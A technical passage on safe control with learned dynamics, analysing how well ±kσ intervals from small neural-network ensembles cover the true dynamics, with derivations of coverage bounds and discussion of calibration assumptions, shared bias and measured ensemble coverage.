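| Command | Bound that depends on the command | Fixed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The fixed bound is valid whenever the box is, but it recovered less of the pendulum's safe set.

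The two bounds lead to different commands when the sign of the gain is unclear. With the fixed bound, the controller applies the full command in the direction of the estimated gain, because a smaller command wouldn't reduce the allowance for gain error. With an estimated gain of 0.12 and a command limit of 10, the expected effect is 1.2 and the allowance is 1.5, a net loss of 0.3. With a limit of 2, the net loss would be only 0.06, so a stronger motor makes the computed safe set smaller. With the command-dependent bound, a stronger motor can't shrink the set, because the controller doesn't have to use the extra power.

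Another simplification is to learn the model error as a function of the state alone. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) criticises earlier work for doing this, mainly because it can make safe controllers inefficient to compute and suboptimal. The simplification can also hide errors that depend on the input. Suppose the model's input gain is wrong by 0.1 and all recorded commands were close to 2. The learned correction is then about 0.2, whatever the command. At a command of 10 the real error is 1.0, so the correction is too small by 0.8.

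### Which commands the data contain

Separating drift from gain takes different commands at similar states, and it works better the further apart the commands are. Suppose an engineer knows the total rate of change at one state to within ±0.01, at two different commands. The line through the two values gives the drift and the gain, with these largest possible errors:

| Commands tried | Error in gain | Error in drift | Total error at u = 10 |
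|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With the narrow band, the model is accurate to 0.01 on the commands tried, but its error can be ninety times as large at full command. Held-out samples from the same band wouldn't reveal the larger error.

Taylor and colleagues prove that, with m commands, a bounded uncertainty set requires m + 1 samples whose vectors (u, 1) are linearly independent. For a single command, this means two different values. The samples can come from anywhere in the state space, but the set may be huge unless samples with varied commands are nearby, because the allowance for each sample grows with distance, as in the method of Choi and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues assume that the rate of this growth is known.

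Data recorded under a fixed controller can fail this test completely. Suppose a machine's next state is ax + bu, its controller always applies u = −x, and the state halves at each step. The recordings fit a = 1 and b = 0.5 perfectly, but they also fit a = 0 and b = −0.5, where the command has the opposite effect. More data from the same controller can't show which pair is correct.

The usual remedy is *persistent excitation*, which requires the recorded pairs of state and command to vary in every direction. *Synthesizing Safety Controllers for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2022) shows that, without this condition, the set of linear systems that could have produced the data is unbounded. An ensemble trained on data that doesn't meet the condition still gives a finite σ. Its value depends on how the members' starting weights and training happened to split the total into drift and gain, so it can't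 replace the missing data.

Adding small random changes to the controller's commands makes the data more varied, but trying unusual commands on a real machine can be dangerous. Castañeda and colleagues suggest that safety may need less than full excitation, since the data have to identify only one direction that works. They tested their controller on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The car had twice the mass assumed in the nominal model, so the wheel force accelerated it half as much as expected. The first data came from a run in which the nominal controller violated the safe distance. In later runs, the new controller stopped when it found no command it could guarantee, always before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 samples, it could complete the task.

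A real car, unlike a simulated one, can't be paused when no command passes the test. Most methods assume a safe backup controller for this case. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) instead let the controller collect more data while it runs, using the barrier function to choose informative commands. They prove safety without a backup under their assumptions.

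### The region where the bound applies

The lemma's premise covers every state, but the data don't, and a network gives an output even for states far from the data. An engineer therefore needs to specify a bounded region and show that the machine stays in it.

One way is to treat leaving the region as a failure. If ℓ(x) is the distance to the original failure region and r(x) the distance to the edge of the region where the bound applies, positive inside it, the game can use

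$$\ell'(x)=\min\{\ell(x),\,r(x)\}$$

This reasoning isn't circular, because the bound holds while the machine is inside the region, and the controller can keep it there while the bound holds. In the pendulum experiment, failure depended only on the angle. An engineer whose data stop at 5 rad/s would also count higher speeds as failures, and would rule out some states from which the real pendulum could recover by moving faster than that.

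The region should contain pairs of states and commands, since a dataset might include full torque only near the upright position. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* and the safety filter UPSi both restrict operation to pairs where the learned model's uncertainty is low enough.

Outside the region, the safe controller has no guarantee of getting the machine back, because it computes its commands from the same unreliable model. Fisac and colleagues warn that acting too late can mean a "complete loss of guarantees" if the machine enters a region where the model is consistently wrong. They also calculate how long a correct box stays correct. If the real error is inside the box by a margin ρ, the box remains valid for at least

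$$\Delta t=\frac{\rho}{(L_d+L_D)\,C}$$

where L_d and L_D limit how fast the real error and the box change from state to state, and C is the state's maximum speed. With ρ = 0.2, L_d = 0.5, L_D = 0.3 and C = 5, this is 0.05 seconds, or five steps of a controller running at 100 Hz. The formula requires the real error at the current state, which the engineer can only estimate.

### Noise without a hard limit

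If the process noise in a component never exceeds w̄, the engineer can add w̄ to that component's half-width and keep the guarantee. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because every value has a positive probability density.

The risk from noise grows with the length of the run because new noise enters at every step, unlike the risk that a uniform bound fails. Gaussian noise has a 0.27% chance of exceeding three standard deviations at any one step, and a 93% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent steps, or ten seconds at 100 Hz. For five standard deviations, the chance is 0.06% over 1,000 steps but 44% over a million, or just under three hours.

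*Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023) notes that a system with unbounded noise will almost surely leave any bounded set eventually. If every step has at least some fixed chance of pushing the system out, the probability of staying inside shrinks towards zero. A guarantee for unlimited time, like the one Wang and colleagues computed for their TurtleBot, therefore cannot be given under such noise. The paper instead bounds the *K-step exit probability*, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps.

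Researchers disagree about whether to assume that noise is bounded. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, defend the assumption for safety-critical machines because disturbances such as wind gusts are bounded in practice. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that disturbances with known bounds are uncommon in practice and that assuming them makes controllers overly conservative. Both can be right, because a gust can have a maximum strength that nobody knows, but the guarantee requires a value for that maximum.

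A common compromise is to fit a Gaussian to the noise and cut it off at a chosen probability, for instance at three standard deviations for 99.7%. This gives a hard bound only if the real noise never goes beyond the cut, and knowing the standard deviation isn't enough to ensure this. Uniform noise stays within the three-standard-deviation cut because it never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations. But if a gust of ±1 occurs in 1% of steps and there is no other noise, the standard deviation is 0.1 and every gust exceeds the cut at 0.3.

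*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026), which introduced UPSi, uses both approaches. Its theorem assumes that the real noise has a known bound and that the networks never underestimate the noise's variance. In a cart-pole test where the researchers supplied the bound, 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted sets. The bound is often unknown in practice, so in their learning experiments they cut off a Gaussian instead. They acknowledge that this lacks theoretical rigour, although it approximated the reachable states well.

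Fisac and colleagues address a related objection, that a Gaussian belief is inconsistent with a bounded model error. They reply that the box derived from the Gaussian is always bounded, so the game remains well defined. This resolves the mathematical inconsistency, but the real error can still lie outside the box.

If the noise is Gaussian, the engineer can choose a cutoff that covers a whole run. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.001%, which puts the cutoff at 4.42 standard deviations. For a million steps it is 5.73. The increase is small, but both cutoffs rely on the noise being Gaussian far out in the tails, where an ordinary dataset has no samples to check this against.

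Estimating a hard bound from data has the opposite problem, because the largest noise seen so far can't exceed the true maximum. Li and colleagues show that their basic estimate is also never too high, so an uncertainty set built from it may exclude the true system. They add a correction that makes the estimate an upper bound with high probability. How quickly the largest observed value approaches the maximum depends on the noise distribution. Uniform noise falls in the outer tenth of its range once in ten samples on average, but a Gaussian truncated at three standard deviations falls there only once in about 235.

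*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) starts from a noise set known to be large enough to contain the noise and shrinks it to fit the recorded noise. For a system with two state components, 1,410 independent samples ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the smaller set misses at most 1% of future noise, which still allows about ten misses in 1,000 steps. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the linear dynamics exactly and can subtract them from the measurements to recover the noise. With a learned model, this subtraction leaves model error along with the noise.

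## Choosing the multiplier

A ±3σ interval suggests 99.73% coverage, because that share of a Gaussian distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The percentage holds only for the exact mean and standard deviation, and five networks give only rough estimates of both. Wang and colleagues attach no percentage to their multiplier of 3, but *Data-SUITE* (2022), which searches datasets for unusual examples, does build Gaussian prediction intervals from five networks, assuming that the outcomes are normally distributed.

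The coverage of a given multiplier depends on how the true value relates to the ensemble members' predictions. A generous assumption is that the true value behaves like a sixth member, drawn from the same distribution as the other five. There is no strong reason to believe this, because training doesn't produce the true value. But the assumption shows what coverage a multiplier could achieve if the members' spread reflected their actual error.

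### Five Gaussian draws

Suppose that the M predictions at one state and the true value f are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ. The gap f − μ then has variance τ²(1 + 1/M), where the 1 comes from the scatter of the true value and the 1/M from the scatter of the members' average. The engineer doesn't know τ and has to use σ, which varies from one ensemble to the next. Dividing the gap by σ gives a ratio whose distribution doesn't depend on τ:

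$$\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M+1}}\ \sim\ t_{M-1}$$

Here t with the index M − 1 is Student's t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For the interval μ ± kσ to contain f with probability 1 − α, the multiplier must be

$$k=t_{M-1,\,1-\alpha/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M-1}}$$

where the first factor is the distribution's (1 − α/2)-quantile.

With five members and k = 3, the coverage is 93.0%, even under the generous assumption. The interval ±3σ therefore misses the true value about 26 times as often as it would with the familiar 99.73% coverage. If the software divides by four instead of five when it computes σ, the coverage is 94.8%. Reaching 99.73% takes a multiplier of about 8.1, or 7.3 with division by four.

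| Members | Coverage of ±3σ | k for 95% | k for 99.73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.2% | 6.1 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 99.0% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 2.1 | 3.2 |

A multiplier copied from a paper therefore gives a different confidence level if the number of ensemble members changes. Training ten networks instead of five makes the 99.73% intervals nearly 40% narrower on average, which may justify the extra computing time.

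Errors in σ cause most of the lost coverage. If the engineer knew τ and had to estimate only the centre, ±3τ would contain the true value 99.4% of the time. But with five Gaussian draws, σ is less than half of τ in 13% of cases, which makes the interval less than half as wide as ±3τ. The 93.0% is an average over ensembles. At a state where σ is exactly half of τ, ±3σ contains the true value only 83% of the time.

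If τ is the same everywhere, a controller that prefers states where σ is small will steer towards states where σ underestimates τ, so coverage at the states it visits will be lower than 93.0%.

For the pendulum at 0.5 rad, raising k from 3 to 8.1 widens the interval for the acceleration from ±0.57 to ±1.54 rad/s². At 1.8 rad, the same change raises the upper end of the interval from 13.42 to 14.15 rad/s², still below the true value of 14.33. The t-distribution's correction for having few members doesn't account for errors that all the members share.

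### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

The predictions of five networks need not be Gaussian. For instance, training might lead most networks to one solution and a few to a very different one. A weaker assumption is that the five predictions and the true value are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution.

If there are no ties, the true value is then equally likely to have any of the six ranks, from smallest to largest. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses the same argument for a new observation from the same distribution as earlier ones. The true value lies between the smallest and largest predictions if it has one of the four middle ranks, so the members' range covers it with probability exactly 2/3. With ties, the probability is at least 2/3. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) treats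 the general inequality, which becomes an equality for continuous distributions, and notes that much of conformal prediction is based on it. For M members, the range covers the true value with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1), so 95% coverage takes 39 members.

Small samples reduce coverage even when the ensemble is much larger than five. *PathFM* (2026), a forecasting model that draws many possible futures and takes its intervals from their quantiles, gained 4 percentage points of coverage for its 80% intervals when the number of draws rose from 32 to 1,024 with the same model weights. Counting ranks predicts a similar gain, about 5 points with the usual quantile interpolation.

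Weather forecasters use ranks to check whether the true value behaves like another member of the ensemble. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learned weather model, records the rank of the observed value among the ensemble's forecasts for each time and place. The histogram of these ranks is flat if the observation and forecasts are exchangeable, but U-shaped if the ensemble has too little spread, because the observation then falls too often near or beyond the extremes. An engineer with a simulator can make the same plot for learned dynamics.

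The ±3σ interval is wider than the range of five members, and it has a better guarantee. To see this, put the true value and the members together and express each of the six values as a deviation from their common mean, in units of their common standard deviation. The squares of these six deviations add up to 6. Some algebra shows that the true value lies outside μ ± kσ exactly when its own squared deviation exceeds

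$$\frac{Mk^2}{M+1+k^2}$$

For M = 5 and k = 3, this threshold is 45/15 = 3. At most one of the six squares can exceed 3, since two such squares would add up to more than 6. Each value is equally likely to be the true one, so the true value lies outside the interval with probability at most 1/6. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 5/6, or 83.3%.

With five members, 3 happens to be the smallest multiplier that achieves this. For k between 2 and 3, two of the six values can exceed the threshold, so the guarantee drops to 2/3.

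### Why a larger multiplier doesn't help

With five members, no finite multiplier k raises the guarantee above 5/6. Suppose five 7.0s and one 9.0 are put in random order, with the first five as the members and the sixth as the true value. The six values are exchangeable, and the true value is 9.0 with probability 1/6. In that case all the members equal 7.0, so σ and kσ are zero, and the interval is a single point that excludes the true value.

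The guarantee still fails when the networks disagree slightly, as real networks always do. If the five predictions differ by tiny amounts, σ is positive, but for any chosen k the differences can be so small that the interval doesn't reach 9.0. The pendulum at 1.8 rad is a similar case, where the five predictions are close together and the true value is far away.

The six values in the example aren't independent. Independent draws also have a ceiling, though a higher one. Suppose each draw is 7.0 with probability 5/6 and 9.0 with probability 1/6. There is then a 6.7% chance that the five members agree with each other but differ from the true value, so no finite multiplier can guarantee more than 93.3% coverage for independent draws.

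For any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality says that a value lies k or more standard deviations from the mean with probability at most 1/k². For k = 3, this gives a coverage of at least 88.9%. Pukelsheim (1994) proves in *The Three Sigma Rule* that the coverage rises to at least 95.1% if the distribution's density has a single peak. A larger k brings the guarantee as close to 100% as the engineer likes, so the limit comes from estimating the standard deviation, not from the choice of k.

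| What the engineer knows or assumes | Guaranteed coverage of ±3σ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, exact mean and standard deviation | 99.73% |
| Single-peaked density, exact mean and standard deviation | 95.1% |
| Any distribution, exact mean and standard deviation | 88.9% |
| Gaussian, both estimated from five members | 93.0% |
| Exchangeable values, both estimated from five members | 83.3% |

The statisticians Saw, Yang and Mo extended Chebyshev's inequality to an estimated mean and variance. For N samples and a standard deviation s computed by dividing by N − 1, their bound on the probability that the next value lies at least λs from the sample mean is

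$$\frac{1}{N+1}\left\lfloor\frac{(N+1)\,(N^2-1+N\lambda^2)}{N^2\lambda^2}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With N = 5 and λ = 3, the fraction is 1.84, which rounds down to 1, so the bound is 1/6. As λ grows the fraction falls towards 1.2, which also rounds down to 1. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, generalise the bound to several components and show that it approaches the ordinary Chebyshev bound as the number of samples grows.

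An ensemble of M members can guarantee a probability of at most M/(M + 1), so a larger ensemble allows a stronger guarantee. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 members and, with 19, a multiplier of about 4.7. A 99.73% guarantee needs at least 370 members and, with 370, a multiplier of about 19. Few engineers will train 370 networks, but many have hundreds of held-out samples, which is one reason to choose the multiplier from errors measured on those samples instead.

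### Members inside their own interval

The predictions of a five-member ensemble always lie inside their ±3σ interval, so plotting them against it can't show whether the interval is wide enough. *How Deviant Can You Be?* (Samuelson, 1968) shows that none of M numbers can lie more than √(M − 1) standard deviations from their mean, which is two standard deviations for five members.

To prove it, let d be one member's deviation from the mean. The other M − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, so the squares add up to at least d²/(M − 1). All squared deviations together add up to Mσ², which gives

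$$M\sigma^2\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{M-1}=\frac{M\,d^2}{M-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |d|\le\sqrt{M-1}\;\sigma$$

A member of a five-network ensemble can lie at most 2σ from the ensemble mean, and a member of a ten-network ensemble at most 3σ. A ±3σ interval therefore contains every member of an ensemble of up to ten networks, whatever they predict. For example, if four networks predict 7.0 and the fifth predicts 1,000, the fifth is still exactly 2σ from the mean.

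The engineer can test the interval on a network that was not used to compute it. One way is to train a sixth network and count how often its predictions fall inside the interval of the first five. Another is to leave out each member in turn and compare it with the rest. If the predictions are Gaussian, the sixth network's should fall inside ±3σ at about 93% of states. A lower figure would show that even a network trained in the same way often predicts values outside the interval. A high figure would be only weak evidence that the interval contains the true dynamics, because all six networks could share an error.

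### Many intervals at once

The controller relies on every interval in the box at every step. The pendulum's box has four intervals, so a controller running at 100 Hz uses 400 of them in one second. If each interval contains its true value with probability 99.73% and failures are independent, all 400 hold with probability 0.9973⁴⁰⁰, or about 34%. But five Gaussian members give a probability of only 93.0% per interval, so all four intervals at a single state hold only 75% of the time.

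If the 400 intervals always failed together or held together, they would all hold with probability 99.73%. Real systems usually lie somewhere in between, but the *union bound*, which adds up the individual risks, holds for any kind of dependence:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one interval fails}]\ \le\ \sum_i\Pr[\text{interval }i\text{ fails}]$$

For 400 intervals with a failure probability of 0.27% each, the sum is 108%, which gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one fails. To have all 400 hold with probability at least 99%, the engineer can give each interval a failure probability of 0.0025%. If τ is known and the predictions are centred on the true mean, this takes a multiplier of 4.2. With σ and μ estimated from five Gaussian members, it takes a multiplier of about 27, because the t-distribution has heavy tails. An interval that wide will often leave the robust safe set empty.

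If failures were independent, the allowed failure probability for each interval would rise only from 0.00250% to 0.00251%. The union bound is much too conservative only when failures tend to happen together, as they probably do along a smooth trajectory. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) sets error bounds for a learned model from held-out data and describes two ways to combine them over time. One adds up the failure probabilities of the individual steps. The other, which the paper calls more efficient, uses a single bound for the whole time series, so the allowed failure probability doesn't have to be divided among the steps.

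Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee for several components is even weaker. The union bound raises the limit on the miss probability from 1/6 for one interval to 4/6 for the pendulum's four, which leaves a guaranteed coverage of only 1/3. With six components, the actual coverage can be zero. Suppose six exchangeable vectors have six components each, and in each component a different vector departs from a value the other five share. Whichever vector is the true one, the five ensemble members agree exactly in the component where it differs, so σ is zero there and the box always misses the true vector. Exchangeability alone therefore guarantees no coverage for five members and six or more components, whatever the multiplier, and this includes the TurtleBot's box, which has eight components.

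The example is artificial, and real errors are unlikely to be arranged so badly, but claiming a positive joint coverage for such a box still requires a further assumption about the distribution. The union bound alone also can't give a uniform bound, because a region contains infinitely many states. A finite sum covers them only if the engineer also knows how fast the error can change between states.

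### Intervals from a few retrained networks

Statisticians can compute valid confidence intervals from a handful of trained models. They usually use the *bootstrap*, which refits the model to resampled datasets and uses the variation between the fits to estimate the error of the original fit. Ordinary bootstrap intervals need many refits. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) cites earlier advice to use at least 19 refits for a 95% interval, a minimum that follows from counting ranks.

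Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, reduces the minimum to one. Let ψ̂ be the estimate from the original data and ψ̂₁ to ψ̂_B the estimates from B resampled datasets. The interval is

$$\hat\psi\pm t_{B,\,1-\alpha/2}\,S,\qquad S^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat\psi_b-\hat\psi\big)^2$$

As the dataset grows, the error of the original estimate and the deviations of the resampled estimates from it become independent draws from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution. The ratio of the error to the root mean square of the deviations therefore approaches a t-distribution with B degrees of freedom, and the coverage approaches 1 − α for any B. The shared distribution is similar to the earlier assumption that the true value behaves like another member, but here it follows from conditions on the estimator.

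Lam compared this interval with others on a simple problem, estimating a quantile of an exponential distribution from 100 samples. With five resamples and a target coverage of 95%, the standard bootstrap interval with a Gaussian multiplier covered the true value 86% of the time, and the cheap bootstrap interval 92%. The cheap bootstrap's intervals were about a third wider. With a single resample it also reached 92%, but its intervals were almost four times as wide as with five. The multiplier is 12.7 for one resample and 2.6 for five.

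A neural network adds a complication, because two networks trained on the same data differ. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, split the error of a trained network into three parts:

- *Procedural variability* comes from randomness in training, such as the starting weights.
- *Data variability* comes from having a finite, noisy sample.
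- *Approximation error* is what would remain with unlimited data, because the network can't represent the true function exactly.

If all members share one dataset, their spread reflects only the procedural variability. If this were the only source of error, the true value would be the centre of the distribution that produces the members, and an interval of ±3σ around the mean of five Gaussian members would cover it 99.6% of the time. This argument fails when there is data variability, because a noisy or unrepresentative dataset shifts all members in the same direction. Resampling the data for each member adds some data variability, but Huang and colleagues point out that it mixes the two sources and doesn't directly give a confidence interval.

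They first remove the effect of the starting weights. For the original data and each resampled dataset, they train the network as usual, then train a second network from the same starting weights on artificial labels, which can be zero. The second network's output shows how far the starting weights pull the prediction away from the average over all possible starts. They subtract this output from the prediction, then compute Lam's interval from the corrected predictions. This takes four trainings with one resample and twelve with five. For large datasets, they propose splitting the data into batches instead of resampling it.

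They tested both variants on an artificial function whose true values they knew, with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training samples. In each of the 16 settings, they generated 100 datasets and checked 95% intervals at one fixed test point. The intervals contained the true value for 95 to 100 of the datasets. Coverage was worse in a few further experiments.

Several conditions limit how useful these theorems are to an engineer. They hold in the limit of infinitely many independent training samples, but samples recorded along one trajectory aren't independent. They also assume networks so wide that training behaves like a linear method called kernel regression. In the experiments, each hidden layer had 32 units per training sample. At that ratio, a network trained on the 300 pendulum samples would have 9,600 units per hidden layer, whereas Wang and colleagues used 256. The intervals cover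 the function that the network would learn from unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues argue that this function usually differs negligibly from the true one when the network is very wide.

The intervals are also pointwise, meaning that each is valid at one state chosen in advance, so they don't meet the premise of Wang and colleagues' lemma.

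## Whether the true dynamics lie inside the box

Many researchers who prove theorems about learned dynamics don't derive a multiplier. They assume that a suitable one exists.

### The calibrated-model assumption

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, state this assumption in a form that others still use. Their algorithm refits the model after every episode t, which gives a new mean μₜ and a new σₜ. They call the model *calibrated* if there is a sequence of positive multipliers kₜ such that, in every component,

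$$\Pr\big[\,\forall t\ge 0,\ \forall (x,u):\ |f(x,u)-\mu_t(x,u)|\le k_t\,\sigma_t(x,u)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The multiplier may change between episodes but not between states. With high probability, the bound holds simultaneously for all episodes, states and commands.

Curi and colleagues use the assumption for exploration. Their planner picks the model in the box with the highest predicted reward, so the machine tries whatever might work. If the true dynamics lie outside the box, the machine may learn more slowly than the theorem guarantees, but a machine with a robust controller can crash.

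Recent papers still rely on the assumption. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, extend it to systems in which an adversary also acts, and describe it as "very common in literature" and crucial for exploration. Their pendulum and cart-pole experiments use an ensemble of neural networks and report rewards and costs but not coverage. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, prove their results for Gaussian processes and say that the guarantees extend to other well-calibrated models. They also note that deep ensembles are a common choice for estimating uncertainty.

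Stating the assumption openly makes sense because it isolates the one property of the model that the proof needs. The same theorem then covers any model with this property. Gaussian processes, for example, have it if the true function has a finite norm in their kernel's function space, which roughly limits how rough the function can be. The assumption also concerns only one-step predictions, which are easier to check than predictions over a whole trajectory. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, call it "a natural assumption on our modeling".

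However, none of this shows that an ensemble of neural networks satisfies the assumption. Curi and colleagues write that neural networks are not calibrated in general but can be recalibrated to satisfy the assumption. This is too optimistic because recalibration on held-out data corrects only marginal coverage.

Luo and Ma (2022) are more candid in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, where they call obtaining a dynamics model with theoretically sound calibration a challenging open question, especially when the data shift, and say that their ensemble approximates such a model "heuristically". Their uncertainty set consists only of the ensemble members' mean predictions, a handful of isolated points, so it would contain the true next state only by coincidence. Even so, their controller never violated the safety constraints on four simulated tasks with two to four state components, while the methods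 they compared it with did so many times. As with the TurtleBot, the absence of violations is therefore poor evidence that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics.

### Shared bias and scatter

Suppose an engineer could train infinitely many members in the same way on the same data. Let m(z) be their average prediction at a state and command z, and τ(z) their standard deviation. The *shared bias* is b(z) = m(z) − f(z), the error that remains however many members the engineer averages. The error of a real ensemble's mean is then

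$$\mu(z)-f(z)=\underbrace{b(z)}_{\text{shared bias}}+\underbrace{\mu(z)-m(z)}_{\text{scatter}}$$

If the members' random starts are independent, averaging over all possible ensembles of M members gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu-f)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\tau^2}{M},\qquad \mathbb E\big[\sigma^2\big]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\tau^2$$

A bias shared by all members increases the error but not σ. With five members, the typical σ is 0.89τ, so a ±3σ box starts to fail when the bias reaches about 2.7τ. Adding members doesn't prevent this, since it shrinks only the scatter.

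Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of uncertainty quantification in universal differential equations*, give a similar decomposition into squared bias, variance and noise. They note that researchers often assume the bias is zero, and they do the same, though they concede that neural networks usually have a bias when data are limited. Their variance includes what Huang and colleagues call data variability, which belongs to the shared bias if all ensemble members use the same dataset.

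σ can be much smaller than the actual error. For example, if five members predict 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 and the true value is 2.30, the mean is 2.00 and σ is 0.014, so the true value lies about 21σ from the mean. If the true value and the five predictions were independent draws from the same Gaussian, an error this large relative to σ would occur at only about one state in 15,000.

The engineer could raise k to 21.3 to cover this state, but the same k would apply at every state, including a second one where the ensemble members disagree more and σ is 0.20.

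| Half-width | Where σ = 0.014 and the error is 0.30 | Where σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.04 (misses) | 0.60 |
| 21.3σ | 0.30 | 4.26 |
| 3σ + 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The last row adds a constant to the half-width. This covers the first state and widens the box much less at the second, but the engineer needs evidence that 0.26 is also enough at other states.

The smallest multiplier that covers a whole region 𝒵 is

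$$k^*=\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\frac{|f(z)-\mu(z)|}{\sigma(z)}$$

Where σ is close to zero, even a modest error makes this ratio huge. If the five predictions were a hundred times closer together, k would have to be 2,121 at the first state, and the half-width at the second would be 424. No finite k works if all members agree exactly on a wrong value, as in the earlier example with five 7.0s. Exact agreement is possible. Two members agree wherever their curves cross, and five agree where four equations hold at once. A machine with at least four state components and commands in total has enough dimensions for this to happen at isolated points.

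The assumption that "there is a sequence of multipliers" is therefore less informative than it seems. If the error never exceeds 0.3 and σ never falls below 0.001, then k = 300 is certain to satisfy it, but the box at the second state is ±60. An engineer needs a k small enough to leave a usable safe set. A small k also matters for the theorems. The regret bound of Ganguly and colleagues, which limits the total reward lost while learning, contains the multiplier raised to the power of the episode length. With ten-step episodes, doubling the multiplier multiplies that factor by 1,024.

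### What the members have in common

The most obvious shared cause of error is the data. If a torque sensor reads 5% low, every member learns a gain that is too strong, and resampling the data doesn't help because every sample has the same fault. Members can also share timing errors. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that the published evaluation code for a learned robot model gave every member the command from one step earlier, which raised the average one-step error by 55%.

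Members with the same architecture also tend to make the same approximations. For example, dry friction reverses abruptly when a joint changes direction, and smooth networks of the same design and limited size replace this jump with much the same slope. Some ensembles also share parameters. In the robot model that Singh studied, five small output networks read from one common network, called the *trunk*, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. The members can differ only in how they use the information that the trunk passes on.

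A missing state variable can make σ more misleading as the dataset grows. Suppose the pendulum's motor has a gain of −3.0 when cold and −2.6 when hot, and the model's inputs don't include temperature. If half the samples come from each condition, the average squared error is smallest at a gain of −2.8, and every ensemble member moves towards that value with more data. σ shrinks, but the real gain in either condition is still 0.2 away, which is an error of 0.8 rad/s² at a torque of 4 N·m. Because each temperature gives a different function of state and command, there is no single true function for the box to contain.

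Early stopping can add another shared error. Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data stops falling, to keep the networks from fitting noise. Networks tend to learn the broad shape of a function before its sharp details, so if all members stop early, they may miss the same details.

Away from the data, the members' predictions depend on how their architecture extrapolates. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they eventually continue in straight lines. Suppose the pendulum data end at 1 rad and the members continue with their slope at that point. At 1.8 rad they predict an acceleration of about 18.7 rad/s², but the true value is 14.3. If their slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, σ at 1.8 rad is only 0.16, and the error is almost 28σ. The members' predictions spread out away from the data, but their shared error grows much faster.

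### Measured coverage of dynamics ensembles

Singh tested the ensemble from RWM-U, a method that trains robot controllers inside a learned model and uses the ensemble's disagreement as a penalty. The data were ten 20-second recordings of 45 state components from a walking four-legged robot. The published ensemble's ±1σ intervals for the next state contained 16% of the recorded values, compared with 68% for a correct Gaussian model. The intervals had to be widened to ±6.6σ to contain 68%, so ±3σ intervals contain less than that.

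Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on recordings that the networks had not seen.

| Five-member ensemble | Squared error relative to what σ implies | k for 68% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Published, shared trunk | 174 times | 6.6 |
| Newly trained, shared trunk | 7.6 times | 2.6 |
| Newly trained, separate networks | 2.6 times | Not measured |

The separate networks' errors came closest to what σ implied, but were still larger. The last two rows use only four independent trajectories. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters rather than from separating the networks. The errors also include any process noise in the recordings.

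For one-step predictions, Singh found no clear difference in coverage between training and held-out recordings. The held-out recordings had the same gait and terrain, though, so this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar states. For predictions 100 steps ahead, ±1σ coverage on the published ensemble was only 4.6%, partly because its code feeds the mean prediction back to all members at every step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

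Although its scale was wrong, σ ranked errors well. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means identical ordering. An engineer could reasonably use such a σ to decide where to collect data or which states to avoid. But a robust controller needs the size of the error, which a ranking doesn't provide.

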